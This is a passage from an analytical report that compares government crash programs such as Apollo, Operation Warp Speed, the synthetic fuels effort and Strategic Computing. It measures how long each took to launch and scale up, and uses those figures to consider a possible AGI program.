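| 1963 | 2,552 |
| 1964 | 4,171 |
| 1965 | 5,092 |
| 1966 (peak) | 5,933 |

These figures cover all of NASA, but Apollo accounted for most of the growth. Three quarters of peak spending is $4,450 million, so NASA reached full scale in fiscal 1965, which began in July 1964, after a scale-up lag of about three years. Congress voted money faster than NASA could spend it, and appropriations passed three quarters of their own peak a year earlier.

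The Moon landing came on 20 July 1969, four to five years after the program reached full scale. NASA did not choose a method until July 1962, when it settled on having a small lander separate from the main ship in lunar orbit. To save time, George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight, decided in 1963 to test all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight instead of adding them one at a time. The rocket still did not fly until November 1967. A launch-pad fire had killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA did not fly a crew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968.

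### What a demonstration can and cannot shorten

Proof that something works removes the kind of doubt that delayed the American atomic bomb between 1939 and 1941. Officials can understand a destroyed city even if they cannot judge a calculation of critical mass. A rival's success also makes it politically harder to refuse a project money, even when that success does not show the project will work. Truman backed the hydrogen bomb within months of the Soviet atomic test, which could not show that such a bomb was feasible. Kennedy backed a Moon landing within months of Gagarin's flight, though a single orbit did not show that anyone could land there.

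Hiroshima gave Stalin both proof that an atomic bomb worked and a motive to build one, and his decision was the fastest of the three. But he was also a dictator who could create an agency by decree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of proof. In all three cases, as with American radar, leaders could build on an existing organization: Kurchatov's laboratory, Los Alamos and NASA.

The rival's success did not provide the reactors, the compression idea or the Saturn V. The Soviet bomb project comes closest to an exception, but its engineers still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. A rival's announcement does not have the same effect as a success. Soviet leaders approved a program to land a cosmonaut on the Moon only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and their rocket never flew successfully.

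### Rivals who were not racing

A government can also launch a crash program against a rival that isn't running one. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that this happened twice. The scientists who pushed for the American atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided against a full bomb program in 1942. In the late 1950s American analysts feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, but the Soviet Union had chosen not to build many of its first model. Belfield thinks these mistakes brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and intercontinental missiles by about five years, making the world more dangerous with little benefit to the people who feared falling behind.

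He worries that AI safety experts could repeat the error by calling for an American sprint to AGI out of fear of a Chinese project that might not exist. He wants much better evidence of a rival sprint before anyone supports an American one, and he warns that secrecy makes false beliefs harder to correct.

But the leaders of 1941 had heard of German work on uranium and could not know what Germany would decide the next year. The Allies did not get convincing evidence that Germany was far behind until November 1944, when they captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project had passed its peak spending. If Roosevelt had waited for that evidence and Germany had been trying to build a bomb, he would have learned of his mistake too late. Belfield himself accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew.

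His argument is more persuasive about what happened after the evidence arrived, because starting a program under uncertainty is easier to defend than never reconsidering it. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed.

The missile gap is harder to excuse. The Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's high estimates at the time, and American spy planes had not found the large missile force it expected. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and satellites largely settled the matter only in 1961. That September, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had believed in the gap, remembered the true number as four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

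Belfield's figure of five years still looks too high for missile development. Eisenhower had given the Atlas intercontinental missile top priority in 1955, before anyone talked about a missile gap. The false belief in a gap can therefore explain the size of the later force better than the decision to develop the missile.

Always assuming that the rival is not racing would also have led to mistakes. The CIA made that kind of error about the Soviet atomic bomb. Truman's fear about the hydrogen bomb was closer to the truth. Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948, and in August 1953, nine months after the American Mike test, they tested a weapon that used some fusion fuel.

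The atomic bomb supports one part of Belfield's warning particularly well. The United States built the bomb largely because it feared a German program, and its use of the bomb led the Soviet Union to turn Kurchatov's small laboratory into a crash program within two weeks. Stalin might have built a bomb eventually anyway, but he had known about the American project for years without hurrying.

The table leaves out full-scale dates for the two weapons programs. Both became part of larger weapons complexes that kept growing after the first tests, so the three-quarters rule would no longer measure the original effort.

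| Date on the clock | Soviet atomic bomb | American hydrogen bomb | Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Autumn 1941 | By September 1944 | November 1957 |
| Trigger | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | Gagarin's flight, April 1961 |
| Funded program | August 1945 | March 1950 | August 1961 |
| Full scale | Not dated | Not dated | Fiscal 1965 |
| First result | August 1949 | November 1952 | July 1969 |
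| Launch lag | 2 weeks | 6 months | 4 months |
| Funded program to first result | 48 months | 32 months | 95 months |

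## COVID-19 vaccines and the saving from parallel work

The United States authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop. The government's vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, saved time by running steps at the same time and by paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked, as the Manhattan Project had done with its plants for bomb material. Operation Warp Speed also built on years of earlier research, so eleven months understates how long a government needs to create something new.

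### From the sequence to the first contracts

The virus's genetic sequence came out in January 2020, and the United States confirmed its first case later that month. On 9 February the economic adviser Peter Navarro urged the new White House COVID-19 task force to start a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. Gross and Sampat (2021) report in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* that he wanted "multiple shots on goal" and money that officials could move to the most promising candidates.

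In March and April the Department of Health and Human Services funded Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi to develop vaccines or test them in people. These dates come from GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), an audit for Congress. On 15 May the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments, though Gross and Sampat put the announcement in April. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccine division of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, directed the science, and General Gustave Perna directed operations.

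On the common clock, the publication of the viral sequence is the warning and the first American case is the trigger. The funded program dates from March because the awards made then paid companies to develop vaccines, not just to advise on whether they could. The launch lag is therefore about two months, or about four if the program is dated to the announcement of Warp Speed.

Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress had created in 2006 to fund drugs and vaccines for emergencies. BARDA was 14 years old, not brand new like the research agencies of the war, but it still moved fast. It had stayed small, though, with authority to spend less than $3 billion from 2014 to 2018. By April 2021 its COVID-19 contracts came to $26.5 billion. It also worked with Warp Speed's leaders, who had unusual freedom to make decisions and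 could call on several departments at once.

### How the steps overlapped

Vaccine developers normally take one step at a time. They test a candidate on cells and animals, then on fewer than a hundred healthy volunteers (phase 1), then on a few hundred people at most (phase 2), and then usually on hundreds or thousands (phase 3). Regulators review the results before the company begins mass production. Companies follow this order partly to limit their financial risk, since the later phases cost the most and the results of each phase help them decide whether to pay for the next.

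GAO's *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021) reports that at least half of the six companies in Warp Speed departed from usual practice by starting human trials before they had finished some of the animal studies. They relied on results from other vaccines made by the same method, or ran the animal studies alongside the trials. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its method.

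The trial phases overlapped too. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. One company reviewed its phase 2 results in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Another chose a tolerable dose with the best chance of working rather than looking for the smallest effective one, and accepted that it might be using more vaccine per person than it needed.

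The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, also hurried. It issued guidance in two weeks instead of the usual year, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. The FDA used its emergency powers to authorize the first two vaccines after trials had followed volunteers for a median of two months, whereas a full license application typically has at least six months of safety data.

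All six companies still tested their vaccines on small groups before large ones, and GAO concluded that development generally followed traditional practice. Much of the time saved came from cutting the waits between steps.

The larger financial risk was in manufacturing. A vaccine factory can take months or years to prepare, partly because regulators have to check it. Warp Speed paid companies to start large-scale production during the trials, and by January 2021 five of the six had started.

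It also backed three types of vaccine, with two companies working on each. Pfizer, working with the German firm BioNTech, and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein found on the virus. The body makes the protein and learns to recognize it. Janssen and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Sanofi and Novavax used the protein itself, and theirs was the only one of the three methods with a long record in licensed vaccines.

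### A worked example

Suppose a government has four vaccine candidates, each with a 25 percent chance of working. Testing one takes 12 months and costs $500 million. Building its factory takes 9 months and costs another $500 million. The cheapest plan is to test one candidate at a time and build a factory only after a success. A faster plan is to test all four together and then build one factory. The fastest is to build all four factories during the trials.

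| | One at a time | Four trials together, factory afterwards | Four trials and four factories together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that at least one works | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Average wait for doses, if one works | 35 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Expected total cost | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Expected spending on failed candidates | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion |

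Running the trials at the same time shortens the average wait by 14 months and adds about $0.6 billion to the cost. Building the factories early saves another 9 months but adds $1.7 billion, because on average three of the four factories turn out to be useless.

Whether those 9 months are worth the money depends on what delay costs. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having Warp Speed's production capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States. That is about $4.3 billion a day, so saving less than a week would have justified the program's whole budget of about $18 billion. They also argue that saving less than a day would have been enough, based on a forecast that the pandemic would cost the country $16 trillion, or $26 billion a day. This overstates the benefit, because a vaccine that arrives a day earlier does not prevent a full day's losses.

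The example is too optimistic in one way. It assumes that each candidate's chances are independent of the others', but vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. D'Souza and colleagues show this with a model of twenty real candidates. The four with the best individual chances, 28.8 percent each, would have a 74 percent chance of producing at least one success if their failures were unrelated. But three of them used the same method, so the chance falls to 63 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to almost 66 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine is less likely to work on its own.

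Each extra vaccine candidate also raises the chance of success by less than the one before. In the same model, the best six candidates give a 75 percent chance of at least one success, and all twenty give 87 percent. Some economists wanted the government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. When failure could cost trillions, raising the chance of success by 12 percentage points is worth that much, but few other public projects could justify such spending.

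Warp Speed did better than one would expect from the model. Four of its six vaccines eventually won American approval. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's did not, and the initial production contracts with those two companies were worth $3 billion. The government may have lost less than that, since it could end the contracts early and pay only for work already done.

### Paying for attempts and paying for success

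Economists call it push funding when a government pays a company's costs whether or not the product works, and pull funding when it pays only for success. Pull funding spares taxpayers the cost of failures, but it can cost them more in total when the government wants companies to take part even if their products are unlikely to work.

D'Souza and colleagues give an example with two vaccines that each cost $1 billion to develop. One has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. The second company will try only if success pays at least $10 billion. If the government offers both companies that reward, it can expect to pay $6 billion. Covering both companies' costs directly, which is called push funding, would take $2 billion. But a company that gets its costs back whether or not its vaccine succeeds has less reason to finish, so D'Souza and colleagues favor combining push funding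 with rewards for success, with most of the money paid as push funding.

Warp Speed used both kinds with every company except Pfizer, which turned down development money. In July 2020 Pfizer agreed to sell the government 100 million doses at $19.50 each, to be paid only after the FDA authorized the vaccine and the doses arrived. Moderna got $430 million in April for trials and other development. In August it got a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each, which paid it for reaching milestones even if the FDA never authorized the vaccine. It also earned a bonus of $3 a dose for authorization before the end of January 2021. Including the bonus and the April money, Moderna's first doses cost at least $19.55 each, so the government paid about as much per dose as it paid Pfizer and carried more of the risk.

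In return for development money, five companies let government officials into their factories to watch for problems. Pfizer took no development money and did not let officials in, so the government learned less from it.

### The Defense Production Act

Vaccine makers were competing with companies all over the world for supplies. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week. To avoid such delays, the government used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets federal agencies give a contract a priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill that order before unrated ones if they could not otherwise deliver it on time. It also lets agencies offer companies financial incentives to maintain or expand production in the United States.

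By December 2020 officials had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. All six vaccines, including Pfizer's, eventually had priority, and the companies generally said that this kept supplies coming.

A priority rating moves one buyer up the queue but does not increase the supply. By spring 2021, officials were warning that vaccine orders had begun to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen added that the ratings could encourage firms to stockpile supplies they did not need. The health department blamed the shortages mainly on world demand, which was surely a large part of the problem.

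The law did not help with finding skilled staff. Warp Speed asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to check quality at two factories, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. At one of the factories, military staff who were due to leave in February 2021 had to stay until April because the company was still hiring.

### Promised and delivered

In November 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, said 40 million doses would be available by the end of the year. Officials later promised to distribute 20 million, according to American Oversight's *Challenges in U.S. Vaccine Distribution* (2021). On 15 December, the day after vaccinations began, Slaoui said he expected 20 million people to get their first dose that month, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

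| By 30 December 2020 | Millions of doses |
| --- | --- |
| Promised in November | 40 |
| Promised after the cut | 20 |
| Ready for distribution | About 20 |
| Distributed | 12.4 |
| Administered | 2.8 |

The companies had made roughly as many doses as the reduced promise called for, but fewer than a quarter of those distributed had been given to patients. Late reporting may account for some of the gap. Perna blamed bad weather, the holidays and poor planning by the states, according to The Washington Times (2020). The federal government was also partly to blame. GAO had recommended a national distribution plan in September, but the government had not fully carried out the recommendation by the end of the year. State officials often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. The health department had also scheduled $140 million of the states' $340 million in preparation money for 15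 December, after vaccinations had already started.

Production was also slow at first. Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February 2021, then 24 million a week from late February to the end of March. By 29 March the total was 226 million. At 24 million a week, it would have reached Warp Speed's goal of 300 million about three weeks later.

Daily vaccinations peaked in April 2021, so the program had reached full scale by then, probably in March. The scale-up lag was at most 13 months. Like the armored trucks for Iraq, the vaccines could not be used as soon as they left the factory. They had to wait for clinics and staff, which the program's planners had given much less attention than the trials.

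### What the program inherited

Most of the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before Warp Speed began. D'Souza and colleagues write that the program cut ten years of vaccine development to ten months, but the ten months don't include that earlier work. They also say that Warp Speed could not have moved so fast without it. Over the previous decade, public money had paid for studies of coronaviruses, ways of getting mRNA into cells, and methods of keeping proteins stable. In 2013 DARPA, the military research agency created as ARPA after Sputnik, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to work on mRNA. Janssen had already used its method in an Ebola vaccine, and the National Institutes of Health had trial sites and experienced researchers from its work on other diseases.

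The first human trials also began in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed existed. Pfizer, which took no development money from the program, won the first authorization on 11 December, a week before Moderna. Pfizer benefited from the guaranteed sale, the priority ratings and the FDA's quick work, but it was a large company with customers around the world and would probably have developed the vaccine anyway.

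The program's effect is easier to see in the supply of doses. In March 2021 the government was distributing about 21 million doses a week, and Moderna and Janssen made almost half of them. Moderna was a small company and might not have been able to raise enough money on its own for large trials and factories. Without Warp Speed, the United States would probably have had its first vaccine at about the same time but far fewer doses that spring.

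Britain also ordered several types of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. Its Vaccine Taskforce, set up in April 2020, was led from May by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham. Britain spent much less on development than the United States did, but its regulator authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA. A smaller country could get a vaccine early by choosing well among other people's projects and ordering in advance, provided that someone else had paid for the research.

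### Comparing the pandemic with the war

Gross and Sampat think Operation Warp Speed clearly resembled the American research effort of the Second World War. Both supported rival methods at once, built production capacity before knowing which methods would work, and put speed first. Gross and Sampat also compare the publication of the virus sequence to the Tizard Mission, which brought the magnetron to the United States.

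The differences help explain the trouble with distribution. The military could order its own people to use a new device, but the vaccines were for the whole population and had to go through fifty states and a fragmented health system. The pandemic response was also narrower than the wartime effort. During the war, a single committee coordinated medical research and divided scarce penicillin among the researchers testing it. In 2020 nobody had that job for COVID-19 treatments, and researchers ran many separate trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine. No agency decided which studies of masks or school closures the country needed most, either. Gross and Sampat wrote in June 2021, when Warp Speed had released few of its records, so their account of how it chose its projects is tentative.

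### Where the model would work

D'Souza and colleagues think a program like Warp Speed suits a problem that meets five conditions. The problem is nationally important, urgent, and takes unusual coordination to solve. The goal is a well-defined technology based on mature science, and ordinary profits would not lead private companies to develop it soon enough.

They reject a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease under this test because a cure would make its inventor rich without government help, and scientists still lack much of the basic knowledge. They also use two wartime vaccine efforts to argue that crash programs depend on earlier science. American researchers produced a flu vaccine in under two years because they had been laying the groundwork since the 1930s, while a crash effort to make an anthrax vaccine failed.

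The conditions are sensible, but they come largely from studying a success. Warp Speed's work on treatments is a useful check because it used many of the same methods under the same leaders, though with less money and looser management. Its results were mixed. The antibody drugs it backed lost much of their effect as the virus evolved, which better management could not have prevented.

A program to build AGI would meet the first three conditions more easily than the last two. There is no agreed test for AGI comparable to a vaccine trial, and private companies are already competing to build it. Parallel work would still save time on the parts that engineers already know how to build, such as power plants and data centers. It would help less with an unsolved research problem, because nobody could list the candidate solutions in advance.

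Warp Speed was also short-lived. Slaoui left early in 2021, the new administration dropped the name, and the health department took sole charge of the work at the start of 2022, according to HSToday. D'Souza and colleagues compare such programs to a runner who can sprint for only a few minutes. They say the government then struggled to coordinate work on vaccines for new variants.

| Date on the clock (United States) | Event | When | Months from then to full scale (at most) |
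| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Chinese researchers publish the virus sequence | January 2020 | 15 |
| Trigger | First confirmed American case | January 2020 | 15 |
| Funded program | First federal awards to develop vaccines | March 2020 | 13 |
| (off the clock) | Government announces Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | 11 |
| (off the clock) | First large purchase contracts | July 2020 | 9 |
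| First result | FDA authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | December 2020 | 4 |
| Full scale | Daily vaccinations pass three quarters of their peak | By April 2021 | 0 |

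## Shocks that produced no program, a late one or a failure

The main programs described so far all delivered what their governments wanted, which is largely why people remember them, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens after a shock. Germany considered building an atomic bomb in 1942 and decided against it. The United States took almost seven years after the 1973 oil embargo to set up a synthetic fuel program, then abolished it within another six years. It also cancelled its contract for a new anthrax vaccine, and in 1983 it started an artificial intelligence program whose goals were beyond the science of the time.

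### Selection on success

Levin and Maas select on success, meaning they choose cases because they turned out well, when they ask whether a huge engineering effort could produce AGI. They name five comparable precedents, including the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project. All five were completed through large-scale engineering, and they see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. But a list of finished projects cannot show how often such projects get finished. Their paper mentions "abortive attempts" at large AI projects in a footnote.

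Suppose ten governments suffer similar shocks. Four launch programs within six months and succeed. Three take five years to launch programs, which then fail. The other three do nothing. A historian who studies only the successes will find lags of six months or less. The median lag across all ten, counting the three that never acted as the longest, is five years.

Slow programs are more likely to fail, because alarm fades and a program that starts late has less time to produce anything before its money or political support runs out. People are therefore more likely to forget slow programs, which makes the bias larger.

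Shocks that produced no program are the hardest to find because they leave no agency or factory behind. Historians know a great deal about the German decision largely because the Allies feared a German bomb and captured the scientists and their papers.

### Germany in 1942

Germany organized its uranium research slightly sooner than the United States. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a history of early reactors, reports that in April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. A group of officials also met in Berlin that month and recommended a ban on uranium exports. Within days of the outbreak of war in September, the Army took over the work and seized that group's uranium oxide. The Army held its first meeting of physicists on 16 September, five weeks before Roosevelt's uranium committee met.

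The German scientists also knew which materials could make a bomb and roughly how much it would take. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), which draws on papers from Russian archives, traces what they told the Army. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, reported in December 1939 that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far more powerful than any other. By July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had worked out that a reactor would produce a second explosive, now called plutonium. In February 1942 an Army report put the critical mass at roughly 10 to 100 kilograms. Three months earlier, American reviewers had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms.

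Until late 1941 the German Army saw little need to hurry. Germany controlled most of Europe, and most Germans thought they had nearly won the war. Then the advance on Moscow stalled. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the uranium work for the Army, told the institute directors that the work was justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future." According to Walker, this was the first time the Army had raised the issue of a timetable. The next day, in Washington, James Conant promised his own scientists an all-out effort. On 16 December the German Army decided to cut its funding sharply and return the project to a civilian research council.

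The Army had concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons. The scientists now needed new sponsors, and some risked losing their exemptions from military service. On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg told senior research officials that uranium-235 was an explosive "of unimaginable force" but very hard to obtain. The historian David Cassidy, in his introduction to the English text, *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, finds the talk accurate in all essentials about how a bomb would work.

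Heisenberg spoke again on 4 June (6 June, according to Reed) to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and several military commanders. He said that a working reactor might one day lead to explosives a million times stronger than existing ones, and that atomic energy might suddenly decide the war with America if it lasted several more years. But in both talks he gave no date for a bomb and did not ask for the factories to make one.

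Sources disagree about how much Speer gave Heisenberg. A chapter summary in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) calls the support generous, while *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, a biographical essay, calls the funding modest. Both could be fair, since Heisenberg asked for little and got what he asked for. The essay also argues that the June meeting only confirmed a decision the Army had already made.

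After the war the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. The Manhattan Project's staff peaked at about 125,000.

The scientists later disagreed about whether they had wanted a bomb. Weizsäcker said at Farm Hall that they had failed to build one because the physicists opposed it on principle. Otto Hahn replied that he did not believe this, and another colleague called the claim absurd. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, sympathizes with Heisenberg and writes that the decision relieved him of a moral choice, but does not credit him with sabotage. Walker finds no sign that Heisenberg slowed the research,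 though he thinks Heisenberg could have pushed harder for weapons. Reluctance may explain why nobody asked for a huge program, but the Army had its own reasons to refuse one.

A technical mistake probably did not decide the matter either. Reed reports that a faulty measurement led the Germans to reject graphite for their reactors and rely on scarce heavy water. Walker calls this story a postwar myth. Another physicist traced the bad result to impurities and told the Army, which accepted that very pure graphite would probably work but thought it too expensive.

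German officials recognized the possibility of a bomb and organized research quickly, but never expanded the research into a funded program. That decision looks sound from Germany's point of view. The American program took 42 months from Roosevelt's "OK" to the first test. At that pace, a German program launched in June 1942 would have tested a bomb in December 1945, seven months after Germany surrendered. Germany also had less industry than the United States and was under Allied bombing.

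A crash program would have made sense only if German leaders had expected a longer war and had workers and materials to spare. A specific plan like the MAUD report might have helped, but Britain had that report and still could not spare the resources to build the factories.

### Synthetic fuels after the oil embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States over its support for Israel in that month's war. About three weeks later President Nixon announced Project Independence, which was meant to let the country meet its own energy needs by 1980. He invoked the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but his speech did not create an organization with the money for anything comparable. Congress moved more slowly, setting up an energy research agency in 1974, the Department of Energy in 1977 and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, according to a thesis on synthetic fuels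 (Gerali, 2017).

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's job was to get companies to make substitutes for oil and gas from coal and from shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. Congress created it only after a second shock, the Iranian Revolution of 1979, which pushed up oil prices. President Carter proposed an $88 billion body that would mainly guarantee loans and prices, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. He signed the act creating the corporation on 30 June 1980.

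The program launched 80 months after the embargo, or about 17 months after the Iranian Revolution if that counts as the trigger. The embargo fits the rule better because Nixon immediately treated it as urgent. The earlier agencies do not count as a funded program because their main task was research, while Project Independence was supposed to produce energy.

The act called for 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Hans Landsberg argues in Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* that the 1987 target was hopeless. Meeting it would have taken ten very large plants, each costing $3.5–4.5 billion and using about seven million tons of coal a year, and nobody had built one. At those prices, the ten plants would have cost $35–45 billion, about twice what the corporation could commit at first.

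The law also barred the corporation from any direct role in building or running plants, as GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Management of Demonstration Projects Would Be Limited* (1981) explains. It had to wait for companies to propose projects, and by Landsberg's account its managers behaved like investment bankers checking applicants' credit. Unlike the companies that ran the government's wartime rubber plants, makers of synthetic fuel had to worry about the future price of their product.

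Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, two years after the act, and companies pulled out. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Synthetic Fuels* (1982) describes "a long history of federal flirtation with synfuels", in which the government usually lost interest fairly quickly, but suggests that much of the program might survive this time. In 1984 Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law to close it in April 1986, although the original act had barred closing it before September 1992.

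A few plants were built. Cool Water in California, which had a price guarantee from the corporation, started up in 1984 and turned coal into gas for generating electricity. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota also produced gas, but its owners abandoned it as unprofitable, leaving the Department of Energy with the plant and a $1.5 billion loan it had guaranteed.

The effort failed at three stages. Money for production came almost seven years late, the organization had to reach an impossible target through companies it did not control, and political support faded when oil became cheaper. The loss of support is the most defensible of these failures, because the country then had less need for expensive substitutes, and ten finished plants might have been a very costly embarrassment.

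Landsberg warned that closing the program could prove unwise. He thinks it should have aimed to learn about the technology rather than to meet a production target. A few plants of different types would have served that purpose. If the government had ordered them in 1974 and accepted the risk that oil prices would fall, engineers would have had eight years to work on them before the slump.

### The anthrax vaccine

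In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, killing five people. The country had a licensed anthrax vaccine dating from the 1950s, but officials wanted a modern one. In January 2003, President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Congress passed the BioShield act in July 2004, 33 months after the last letters, and the program had $5.6 billion to spend. That November, the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new vaccine from VaxGen, a small California company, for $877.5 million.

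The National Institutes of Health had been paying VaxGen to develop the vaccine since 2002. If this report counted development awards as the launch, as it does for COVID-19 vaccines, the lag would fall to about a year. But those awards did not cover a stockpile, and BioShield was the first program with the money to buy one.

VaxGen never delivered the vaccine. GAO's *Project BioShield* (2007) lists three main causes, starting with the department's choice of an early-stage company that had not solved many critical manufacturing problems. Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006) reports that a GAO official had criticized the contract months before it collapsed. Officials had signed it before the vaccine had passed its safety tests, the schedule left little room for delay, and VaxGen would be paid only on delivery. Palmer's *Government scraps anthrax vaccine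 contract* (2006) reports that the company had trouble with the vaccine's shelf life. VaxGen missed a deadline to start human trials, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006.

Pfizer accepted similar terms for its COVID-19 vaccine, but it could pay for its own trials, while VaxGen made nothing except the anthrax vaccine. The anthrax order also depended on a single company, whereas Operation Warp Speed could succeed even if some of its companies failed.

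The anthrax project failed at the engineering stage, and the contract left no way to recover. Officials would have done better to pay part of the development costs and support a second company. Congress moved in this direction when it created BARDA, which could pay companies while they were still developing a product. The anthrax failure is therefore part of the history of Operation Warp Speed, but a list of successful programs would omit it.

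### Computers that were meant to reason

A government can also launch a program promptly and fail because nobody knows how to do what it wants. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and hold a conversation in ordinary language. Its research institute opened the following April. The researchers built specialized machines for logical reasoning, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted them. The main project ended in 1992 without producing the conversational computer the ministry had promised.

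Some American officials saw the Japanese plan as a threat before Japan had built anything. In October 1983 DARPA, the military research agency, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a driverless vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The launch lag, measured from the Japanese announcement, was 24 months.

Levin and Maas estimate that DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI. That label is too broad for a plan built around particular military uses, but those uses did require machines to see, plan and understand speech. All three problems were much harder than the planners expected, and Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA misjudged how ready the science was.

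DARPA had the money and the organization in place, but officials overestimated what computers could soon do. In 1940, American officials had made the opposite mistake, underestimating the prospects for an atomic bomb. DARPA could have set smaller goals, but no realistic budget in the 1980s could have bought the computing power and large datasets that later AI systems used.

As a share of the American economy, Strategic Computing also cost less than a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. It is therefore weak evidence about what a full crash program would have achieved, though it is good evidence that officials can misjudge readiness.

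It is hard to recognize a premature launch in advance. The United States accelerated its hydrogen bomb program about a year before Ulam and Teller had the idea that made the bomb workable. Without that idea, the program might now be another example of a government that started too soon.

Levin and Maas argue that such failures are no reason to dismiss a future AGI project, because even if nine out of ten attempts are premature, the one that succeeds would matter enormously. They are right about the stakes, but a government deciding whether to launch a project would still want to know that its odds of success were one in ten.

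### Announcements and money

Nixon announced Project Independence sooner after its trigger than Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, but Project Independence took 20 times as long to produce a funded program. Measuring only the time to the announcement would miss this difference. The table compares four programs that began with a public announcement.

| Program | Trigger | Months to announcement | Months to funded program |
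| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen bomb | August 1949 | 5 | 6 |
| Apollo | April 1961 | 1 | 4 |
| Synthetic fuels | October 1973 | Under 1 | 80 |
| Anthrax vaccine | October 2001 | 15 | 33 |
| Median | | 3 | About 20 |

Counting announcements as launches makes the typical lag look about six times shorter. The two programs that worked received money within three months of the announcement, partly because Los Alamos and NASA already existed. The two that failed had to wait for Congress to create something new. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a program is more likely to fail when its funding comes long after its announcement.

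Governments sometimes fund a program before announcing it. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed two months after making its first vaccine awards, and it kept the Manhattan Project secret until Hiroshima. Announcements are most misleading when a program still needs a new law.

In the table below, the German project has no trigger because its leaders never treated the bomb as urgent.

| | German atomic bomb | Synthetic fuels | Anthrax vaccine | Strategic Computing |
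| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | None | October 1973 | October 2001 | October 1981 |
| Funded program | None | June 1980 | July 2004 | October 1983 |
| Launch lag | No launch | 80 months | 33 months | 24 months |
| End | Army gives up control, 1942 | Corporation closes, April 1986 | Contract cancelled, December 2006 | Program ends, 1993 |
| What broke | Money for a full program | Money, organization and staying power | Engineering and the contract | Recognition of what the science could do |

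## The base rates and how far they can be trusted

Across fourteen programs, the median launch lag was six months and the median scale-up lag was 28 months. Choosing a different event as the trigger changes the launch figure a lot but the scale-up figure very little. Neither figure measures how likely a shock is to lead to a program.

The table puts the cases on the common clock. The dates are this report's own coding, and someone else working from the same histories would choose some of them differently. Where a source gives only a season or a year, the table uses the midpoint. All figures are in months, and a dash means no usable date exists.

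| Case | Warning to trigger | Launch lag | Scale-up lag | Funded program to first result |
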